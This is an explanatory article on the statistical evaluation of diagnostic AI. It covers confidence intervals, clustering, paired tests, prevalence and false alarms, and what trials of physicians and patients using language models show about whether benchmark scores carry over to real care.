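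MAI-DxO scored 83% on 304 cases, with a margin of about 4 points (79% to 87%). If the physicians who could use references answered 56 cases, as those in the preprint did, their score of 36% has a margin of about 13 points (23% to 49%). The intervals are 30 points apart, so chance in the choice of cases can't explain the gap.

These intervals measure only how much the result could vary by chance with a different sample of similar cases. Even a narrow interval doesn't show whether specialists would have done better, whether the judge was too strict, or whether the result would hold for ordinary patients.

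Models and physicians should also be compared on the same cases. Nori and colleagues explain on the project page that the published results combine SDBench's validation and test sets. The preprint plots the models' results on the 56 test cases separately, but its headline figures come from all 304 cases. The simplest improvement would be to report a second score for every system, covering only the cases that physicians answered.

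### Many answers to the same few cases

The formula treats each case as one trial, which is awkward when several physicians answer the same case. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues collected 764 diagnoses from physicians, about 36 from each, on only 56 cases. The margin around 19.9% is about 3 points with n = 764 and about 10 with n = 56.

The 3-point margin is too narrow. A very hard case defeats almost everyone, so 14 wrong answers to it tell us much less about CPCs in general than wrong answers to 14 different cases would. Statisticians call this clustering. A rough correction divides the number of answers by a factor that depends on how alike they are:

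effective number of answers = N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of answers, m is the average number per case, and ρ measures how similar answers to the same case are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different cases) to 1 (everyone gets the same result on a given case). In SDBench, m is about 13.6. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 764 diagnoses would give about as much information as 160 independent ones, and the margin would be about 6 points.

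Answers also cluster by physician, because some physicians are better than others. The bootstrap can account for both kinds of clustering. A program draws 56 cases at random from the original 56, allowing repeats, draws 21 physicians in the same way, and recalculates the score. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Alternatively, a mixed-effects model can estimate each case's difficulty and each physician's ability along with the average difference between groups.

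Small samples also inflate the top physician's score. If all 21 physicians had a true accuracy of 20% and answered 36 cases each, the highest score would typically be about 33%. The actual top score of 41% suggests that some physicians were better than others, but it probably also reflects some luck. Testing the same physicians on new cases would show how much of the score was luck.

### Six experiments with o1

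Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published a broader comparison in *Science* in April 2026. They ran five experiments with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, and a sixth with o1 on records from real emergency patients. These are the first five:

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
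| Differential diagnosis | 143 CPCs from 2021 to 2024 | Listed the right disease in 78.3%, and put it first in 52% | Beat physicians on a subset of 101 cases |
| Written reasoning | 20 teaching cases from NEJM Healer | Perfect R-IDEA score on 78 of 80 responses | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Treatment and next steps | 5 vignettes | Median score 89% | Physicians with their usual resources 34% |
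| Diagnosis | 6 vignettes | Median score 97% | Physicians with their usual resources 74% |
| Estimating probabilities | 5 primary care cases | Similar to GPT-4 | 553 clinicians, whose estimates varied much more |

The researchers also asked the model to choose the next test in 136 of the CPCs. Two physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5% of cases, helpful in another 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. The graders agreed 87% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.26 because most of the grades were "correct".

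The probability experiment covered a skill that the hospital's chest pain test also requires. Clinicians estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result, and the researchers compared their answers with reference values that an expert panel took from published evidence. In the case about cardiac ischemia, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood, o1-preview estimated the probability after the test much more accurately than GPT-4 or the clinicians did.

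Brodeur and colleagues state in their abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all the experiments, but some of their results support only a weaker claim. In the teaching cases, they also measured the share of can't-miss diagnoses included in the first assessment. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than that of attending physicians, residents or GPT-4. For chest pain, where the differential diagnosis has to include aortic dissection, this result matters more than the model's almost perfect R-IDEA scores.

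The diagnostic vignettes illustrate clustering. Twenty-five physicians using their usual resources completed 119 cases between them, all drawn from the same six vignettes. A mixed-effects model estimated that o1-preview scored 20.2 points higher than the physicians, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 40.9. With so few vignettes, even a gap this large could be compatible with no real advantage. The vignettes have never been public, so memorisation is unlikely to explain o1-preview's high score.

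A check for memorisation on the CPCs has a similar weakness. The model listed the right disease in 79.8% of cases from before its training cut-off and 73.5% of later ones, and Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference. Their percentages imply about 109 earlier cases and 34 later ones, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the drop of −10 to 23 percentage points. The test could easily have missed a substantial drop, so its result is weak evidence that there was none.

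The physicians' results in these five experiments came from earlier studies. Reusing them saves physicians a lot of time, but the old and new answers may have had different graders. If the model's graders were slightly more generous, the model could score higher than the physicians without reasoning any better. The researchers could check this by mixing some of the old physician answers with the model's and having the new graders score them all again.

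### The 76 emergency patients

The sixth experiment avoided that problem. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. For each patient, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians wrote up to five diagnoses at three stages: on arrival, after the emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. They worked from the text in the record at each stage.

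Two other attending physicians graded every list without knowing who or what had written it. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

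The model's advantage was clearest when the least information was available. The model led the stronger physician by nine patients on arrival and by only two on admission. The researchers found significant differences only at the first two stages. A benchmark that gave everyone the complete record would have missed most of the advantage.

Two physicians are too few to represent the profession. After the emergency physician's evaluation, o1 led Physician 1 by eight patients, and Physician 1 led Physician 2 by seven. A different pair might have matched the model or fallen well behind it. The two physicians tested were specialists in internal medicine, so the experiment can't show how emergency physicians would have done.

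Brodeur and colleagues also tested the blinding by asking the graders to guess whether each list came from a person or an AI. One grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and identified the source correctly 15.2% of the time. The other answered "can't tell" 94.4% of the time and was correct 3.1% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues consider the blinding successful, which is true for most lists.

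The overall accuracy doesn't show how often each grader was right when guessing. If the percentages are shares of all the lists, as they appear to be, the first grader guessed on only 16.4% of lists but was right about 93% of the time on those. Some lists evidently had a recognisable style. The second grader guessed much less often and was right about 55% of the time. Repeating the analysis without the lists that the first grader identified would show whether o1's lead changed.

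The two graders gave the same score to 54% of the lists, with a kappa of 0.51. Random disagreement like this usually obscures the difference between two groups without favouring either, but it makes a lead of two patients impossible to interpret.

The study's scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, and the gap may well be larger now. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that newer models had replaced it by the time they published. The physicians' answers will stay useful for longer, because the same team can run a new model on the same patients and grade its answers alongside theirs.

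Brodeur and colleagues describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept. Emergency physicians often have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go. Listing the possible diseases correctly is only part of that work. The experiment also used only text, so the physicians could not see how distressed a patient was.

### Comparing answers case by case

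When two systems or people answer the same cases, the best analysis compares them one case at a time. Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 chest pain cases right and a physician gets 75%. Either of these invented patterns could lie behind the scores:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 146 | 120 |
| Only the model right | 14 | 40 |
| Only the physician right | 4 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 36 | 10 |
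| 95% interval for the model's lead | 1 to 9 points | −3 to 13 points |

The model leads by 5 points in both patterns, but only pattern A is good evidence of a real difference. Cases that both got right or both got wrong don't help show which is better. Of the other 18 cases in pattern A, the model got 14 right and the physician got 4, which would be unusual if they were equally good. In pattern B the split was 40 to 30, which could easily be chance.

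If b is the number of cases that only the model got right, c is the number that only the physician got right, and n is the total, the interval is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Brodeur and colleagues used McNemar's paired test to compare o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 shared CPCs. o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 72.9% (P = 0.015). The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The models performed identically on 48 cases, o1-preview did better on 17 and GPT-4 did better on 5. The percentages differ by 11 cases, but 17 and 5 differ by 12, so those two counts probably include differences in grade that didn't affect whether an answer was correct.

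Nori and colleagues used a paired permutation test for SDBench. A program goes through the cases, swapping the two systems' results at random, and then recalculates the difference in accuracy. It repeats this 10,000 times and counts how often the random difference is at least as large as the real one. The panel significantly improved the accuracy of most models. Its gain of 3.3 points over o3 alone was not significant, but the ensemble's gain of 6.9 points was significant.

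Their test was one-sided, so it could detect only improvement. This makes it easier to reach significance, so a tester should commit to a one-sided test before seeing the results. A two-sided test is safer for comparing a model with physicians, because the model could be worse.

Testers can also estimate how many cases they need. If exactly one of the model and the physician is right in about 20% of cases, and their true accuracies differ by 5 percentage points, a test needs about 620 shared cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test with 56 cases is likely to detect only much larger differences.

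A hospital may only want to know that the model is about as good as its physicians. It has to decide beforehand how much worse would be acceptable, for example 3 points. The results support the claim only if the whole interval for the difference lies above −3 points. In Pattern B, the model scored higher than the physicians but narrowly fails this test because the interval starts at about −3.2.

### Repeated runs and new cases

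A language model may answer the same case differently each time. Running a case repeatedly measures this variation but shows little about how the model would do on other cases. Suppose a model answers 20 cases many times. It is always right on nine, always wrong on ten, and right 90% of the time on the last, so its average on these cases is 49.5%.

| Design | Number of answers | Margin for similar new cases |
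|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, one run each | 20 | ±21.9 points |
| 20 cases, 100 runs each | 2,000 | ±21.7 points |
| 200 cases of the same mix, one run each | 200 | ±6.9 points |

The extra 1,980 answers on the same cases reduce the margin by only 0.2 points, because almost all the uncertainty comes from which cases happened to be in the set. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give a margin of about 2 points, which is far too narrow.

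Repeated runs of each case are still needed to show whether a model fails on the same cases every time, which a physician who asks only once would want to know. Imagine one model that is always right on 80% of cases and always wrong on the rest, and another that has an 80% chance of being right on every case. Both score 80%, but taking the majority answer from five independent runs would raise the second model's accuracy to about 94% and leave the first's unchanged.

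In SDBench, the case itself can also vary between runs, because the Gatekeeper may invent different results for the same test. To isolate the model's own variation, a tester would have to save the Gatekeeper's first reply to each request and reuse it. Physicians are harder to retest because they may remember the case. A long gap between attempts helps, as does using a different physician with similar experience, though the second option adds variation between physicians.

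### What to report

The table shows how the hospital might report its chest pain test. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 12 emergency physicians with 3 to 20 years' experience, from two other hospitals |
| Cases | The same 400 patients for both sides; each physician answered 100, so every case had answers from three physicians |
| Information | The history, examination and first test results, in identical text |
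| References | Guidelines and textbooks for the physicians, but no language models; no web search for the model |
| Time and pay | Up to 10 minutes per case, at an hourly rate that did not reward speed |
| Interface | Typed answers, after five practice cases |
| Model | Exact version, test date, full prompt and settings |
| Grading | Two physicians who did not know the source; their guesses about the source were right 52% of the time |
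| Main comparison, chosen in advance | First diagnosis correct: model 82%, physicians 76% |
| Difference | 6 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 11, after resampling both patients and physicians |
| Repeated runs | Five per case; the model was right on some runs and wrong on others in 7% of cases |
| Dangerous causes | The model listed the dissection or embolism in 18 of 20 patients who had one, with an interval from 70% to 97% |
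| Other comparisons | All results published, including those that showed no clear difference |

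## What scores say about the care of real patients

In the hospital's hypothetical report, the model put the correct diagnosis first in 82% of chest pain cases, and the emergency physicians did in 76%. Those figures don't show whether the hospital's patients would do better if physicians used the model. Future patients may differ from those in the test, physicians may reject good advice or follow bad advice, and a better diagnosis doesn't always change how a patient recovers.

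### False alarms

A false alarm is a diagnosis of a disease the patient doesn't have. CPCs and case reports include too few healthy people to measure how often this happens.

Measuring it takes the same two rates as checking a model judge: sensitivity, here the share of people with a disease whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the model clears. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the disease:

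correct alarms = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a model flags aortic dissections with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of patients with chest pain have a dissection. Among 10,000 such patients, 100 have a dissection and the model flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 patients without one, so only 90 of the 1,080 patients it flags (8.3%) have a dissection. That percentage can be very different where dissections are more or less common, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

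| Patients with the disease | Correct alarms per 10,000 patients | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

At 1%, physicians who acted on every alarm would scan 12 patients for each dissection they found. That may be worthwhile because dissections are so deadly.

For a rare disease, specificity affects the share of correct alarms far more than sensitivity does. Raising the model's sensitivity to 99% would make 9.1% of its alarms correct, while raising its specificity to 99% instead would make 47.6% correct. Specificity is measured on patients without the disease, whom most benchmarks leave out.

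The hospital reports that the model listed the dissection or embolism for 18 of the 20 patients who had one, but not how often it listed either disease for the other 380. A model that listed both for everybody would have scored 20 out of 20. The hospital already has the data to calculate specificity, and with 380 patients the margin of error around a specificity of 90% would be about 3 percentage points.

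Adjusting for prevalence can't correct for every difference in case mix. If the benchmark's cases of dissection are all severe and typical, the model's sensitivity will probably be lower among patients who arrive early with vague pain.

### Exam scores and practice scores

Many people have concluded from benchmark results alone that models do worse in practice than in exams. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests, which the review calls a significant gap between knowledge and practice.

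The two ranges aren't on one scale, as some of the individual results show.

| Benchmark | What the percentage counts | Best result in the review |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Exam questions answered correctly from four options | 78.6% (GPT-4) |
| DiagnosisArena | Difficult journal cases in which the first written diagnosis is right | 45.8% (o3-mini) |
| HealthBench | Points earned on physicians' rubrics for health conversations | 60% (o3) |
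| MedAgentBench | Tasks completed in a simulated hospital record system | 69.7% (Claude 3.5) |

A rubric score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the conversations went wrong, so subtracting it from an exam score gives a number with no clear meaning. The models also differ from row to row. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the measures aren't directly comparable and say they have low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks.

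Scores also depend on how hard the cases are. According to the review, practising physicians averaged 20% on the DiagnosisArena cases. If so, a model that scored 45.8% far outscored them, and its low score mostly reflects hard cases.

Some of the review's figures are also inconsistent. No knowledge test in its detailed table has a best result as high as 84%. Its practice group includes questions from the Swedish licensing exam. Its range of 40% to 50% for safety is based on one benchmark, but elsewhere it reports an average of 54.7% on that benchmark and 91.2% for the best model.

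The gap therefore doesn't measure how much ability a model loses between exam questions and patient care, which would require testing the same model on similar cases in both settings. The review cites one study that comes closer, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% in multi-turn conversations. It also cites an analysis of 761 evaluations of medical language models. Only 5% of those evaluations used data from real patient care.

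### Physicians with a model to help them

A model in a hospital usually advises a physician, who makes the decision. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested this arrangement in late 2023. They randomly assigned physicians to use their usual resources with or without a language model. Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes, and graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the answers on a rubric.

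*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises the results. The 50 physicians averaged 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Someone who saw only GPT-4's score might have expected the assisted physicians to score close to 92%.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a trial of 50 physicians could have missed a modest benefit. But two other trials in the same summary also tested a model alone and with physicians, so the three can be roughly compared. The last column below shows the physicians' gain from using the model divided by the model's lead over unassisted physicians.

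| Trial | Task | Without the model | With the model | Model alone | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Diagnosis, 6 vignettes | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff, 2025 | Top-10 accuracy, 302 CPCs | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh, 2025 | Treatment and next steps, 5 vignettes | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

The table shows that a model's lead over physicians is a poor guide to how much it will help them, since the largest lead, 18 points, came with the smallest gain. We can't tell from it why physicians gained so much more in some trials, because the tasks, models and scoring differ.

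A 2026 trial called ALLIANCE tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that physicians can already buy. It has the European Union's CE mark, which allows its sale for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three published cases with or without the model. The cases were Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever, which are all uncommon, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The figures for the physicians' accuracy before they used any help come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

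| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct disease among up to three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the physicians with Prof. Valmed took less than half the time. The 10-point difference in the longer lists wasn't statistically significant.

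The software may have failed to improve physicians' accuracy in the trial because it was no more accurate than they were. Working alone on the same cases, it put the right disease first 33.3% of the time, slightly less often than physicians with their usual resources. Yesil Science instead presents the trial as evidence that a model's high scores fail to carry over to physicians. Anyone who had benchmarked the software on these cases would have correctly expected no improvement in accuracy, though high scores on multiple-choice rheumatology questions could easily have suggested otherwise. But three cases are too few to settle how useful the product is.

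The assisted physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy reached only 33%. Testing the software alone could not have shown this effect on confidence. A physician who is too sure of a heart attack may stop looking for a dissection, so physicians in the chest pain test should also rate their confidence before and after they see the model's answer.

Less experienced people may benefit more from using a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% in the control group. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a disease that inflames blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The cases and software differed from those in ALLIANCE, so experience may not be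 the only reason for the larger gain.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

A patient who consults a chatbot at home has to decide what to tell it and which of its suggestions to believe. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as that of a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants named the conditions they had considered and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

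The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Stage | How often a relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| The model's answer when it had the full scenario | 94.9% |
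| The model's messages during a participant's conversation | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Participants using their normal methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those using a chatbot. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right course of action. Even on their own, the models chose it only 56.3% of the time.

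In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant supplied more later in only seven of those. The models named about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, and participants were hardly better at picking the relevant ones. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

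The participants weren't ill, and real patients might describe their own symptoms more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. The researchers collected the data in 2024, so today's chatbots may ask better questions. These results are strong evidence that we can't assume a score on complete cases applies to conversations, but weak evidence about how often people using current models make mistakes.

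Bean and colleagues also checked whether two kinds of benchmark would have predicted their results. For the first, they selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' results, scenario by scenario. Model accuracy and user results were largely uncorrelated. In some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

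They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated users' results were only weakly related to real people's choices about what to do, and not at all to the conditions real people named. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users chose the right action either every time or never, whereas real people's results varied much more. A hospital that tests a model on simulated patients should therefore check some of the results with real patients.

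### Studies in clinics

Studies of real appointments avoid the problem of role-playing, although they introduce others. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults discussed their symptoms with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their clinicians received the conversation and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before seeing the patients.

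Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's record. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the first three diagnoses in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know who had written what rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses similar in quality, but preferred the clinicians' plans for practicality and cost.

AMIE did slightly better in earlier tests with actors. According to the *Nature Medicine* comment, versions of AMIE had a top-3 accuracy of 90% in one study and 80% in another, and beat primary care physicians both times. The underlying models and the cases differed, so the lower figure in the clinic doesn't prove that real patients are harder to diagnose. Unlike the physicians in the actor studies, the clinicians in Boston could examine the patient and read AMIE's suggestions.

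The accuracy figures are less reliable because the clinicians could see AMIE's suggested diagnoses. If those suggestions influenced the diagnosis in a patient's record, AMIE was scored against an answer it had helped to shape. Eight weeks of further tests and visits would correct some of the resulting wrong diagnoses, but not all of them. Withholding AMIE's list from a randomly chosen half of the clinicians would show how large the effect was.

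The patients were also a selected group. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies, mental health complaints, people with more than one main complaint, people whose primary language wasn't English, and anyone who had only a phone to type on. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety, but with 100 conversations the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3.6%. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE left patients better off.

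Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial ran in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use the clinics' record software with or without a language model that commented on their notes. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures over the next 14 days, as judged by experts.

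Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or with none. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the model and 401 to the other.

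Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits saw a clearer improvement. Officers with the model had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The experts graded the notes, so some of the gain may reflect better writing rather than better care. Even a real improvement in diagnosis may have little effect on an outcome that is already good for 98% of patients, many of whom would recover from their infections anyway.

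A small improvement in patient outcomes would be hard to detect. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, before allowing for clustering by clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths, could require more than 100,000 patients.

A model can score well on average and still make harmful recommendations. The earlier paper *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians found that the model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, but that it included actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Of those 115 recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes. In another 8.0% of visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that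 was gone after the model's advice. A benchmark of the model alone would have counted its harmful suggestions, but not how many of them clinicians accepted.

### Checking benchmarks against hospital records

Benchmark scores may not carry over to patient care, so they need to be checked against it. Alaa and colleagues proposed in 2025 that every medical benchmark should state what it measures and that hospitals should test that claim against their own records. A hospital would run the same models on the benchmark and on its patients' notes, then publish how well the results agreed. The records would not have to leave the hospital. Researchers could then rank benchmarks by how many hospitals had validated them.

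The main test would be predictive validity, or how well a score predicts a later result that matters. Researchers already study this for people, for instance by comparing physicians' licensing scores with their later professional success.

The team tested seven models, five of them from a leaderboard of medical language models, on MedQA and hospital notes. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the two, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.06. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.72, so MedQA could be either useless or fairly good for predicting accuracy on the notes.

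The results for individual questions are a little more favourable to MedQA. Each model was 1 to 14 points more accurate on notes matched to questions it had answered correctly than on all the notes.

A hospital can use its records to check whether a benchmark predicts a model's accuracy on real cases, but not whether physicians would use the model well or whether patients would benefit.

### What benchmarks are good for

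Alaa and colleagues defend benchmarks against critics who would abandon them and judge models only by their effect on clinical decisions. They argue that most researchers cannot install a model in a hospital, and that a simulated clinic is itself a constructed test that someone would have to validate. A benchmark can also compare dozens of models on the same cases for a few hundred dollars, and anyone with access to the cases can repeat the comparison. By contrast, the Kenyan trial needed 16 clinics and almost three months of enrolment to test one product.

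Benchmarks are also useful because companies replace their models faster than researchers can run trials. The Oxford team tested chatbots in 2024 and published the results in 2026. A hospital that waited for trials would only have results for older models, but it can run its chest pain cases on a new model within a day.

Benchmarks also help identify models that should never reach a trial. A model that often misses a dissection when given all the findings is unlikely to do better in a busy emergency department, and exposing patients to it would be hard to justify. AMIE was tested with patient actors before it was used in a closely supervised study in a clinic.

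However, a knowledge test used as a filter may reject good models. In the experiment with hospital notes, Llama 3 had the second-lowest MedQA score of the seven models but the best accuracy on the notes, so a hospital that required at least 60% on MedQA would have rejected it. A knowledge test may also let unsafe models through. The *Nature Medicine* comment describes NOHARM, a benchmark based on 100 real requests from primary care physicians to specialists. The 31 models tested gave advice with the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and their safety was only moderately correlated with their scores on existing knowledge benchmarks. It would be safer to reject only models that fail the knowledge test badly, and to test for harm separately.

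### Plotting scores against results in use

The most direct way to test how well a benchmark predicts care is to plot each model's benchmark score against the results when people used the model. If the benchmark has predictive validity, models with higher scores should produce better results.

The Oxford study came closest to this, but it had only three models, and most of the variation in its graph was between scenarios. It could therefore show that MedQA failed to predict which scenarios people would find difficult, but not whether a better model would have helped people more. It also used 236 questions, or about 24 per scenario, which makes each benchmark score imprecise and can hide a real correlation.

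For chest pain, the hospital and its partners could randomly assign emergency physicians' shifts to one of several models or to no model. Every model would have the same interface and instructions, because otherwise a good interface could make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. Before the trial, the researchers would record the benchmark scores and choose the outcome, for example a correct diagnosis when the patient leaves the emergency department, confirmed 30 days later by people who don't know which model, if any, the physician used. They would count missed dissections and unnecessary scans separately.

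This table shows invented results for six models. The last column is the change in correct diagnoses compared with shifts that had no model.

| Model | Licensing exam | Chest pain benchmark | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 61% | +3 points |
| B | 90% | 74% | +4 |
| C | 88% | 70% | +5 |
| D | 85% | 52% | −1 |
| E | 94% | 66% | +1 |
| F | 87% | 80% | +6 |

The exam scores have almost no correlation with the change in correct diagnoses (−0.02), while the chest pain scores have a strong one (0.88). On average, the change in correct diagnoses was about 2.3 points higher for every 10 additional points on the chest pain benchmark. The exam scores may have been poor predictors partly because they varied so little, with all six models between 85% and 94%. A good study would include some weaker models, if they were safe enough to use.

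Six models are also too few to measure a correlation reliably. Even the correlation of 0.88 has a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.99. If the true correlation were 0.5, the researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Each data point also needs many patients. If physicians without a model are right 76% of the time, 1,000 patients per group would give each change a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points, about as large as most of the changes in the table. Seven groups of that size would require 7,000 patients.

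The researchers could therefore start with recorded cases. Physicians would diagnose past patients with help from different models, and the vertical axis would show the physicians' accuracy. This would cost far less, put nobody at risk and allow for many more models. It can't show whether patients recover faster. But if a benchmark doesn't predict even how well physicians diagnose recorded cases with a model's help, the hospital has little reason to trust it to predict what will happen to patients.
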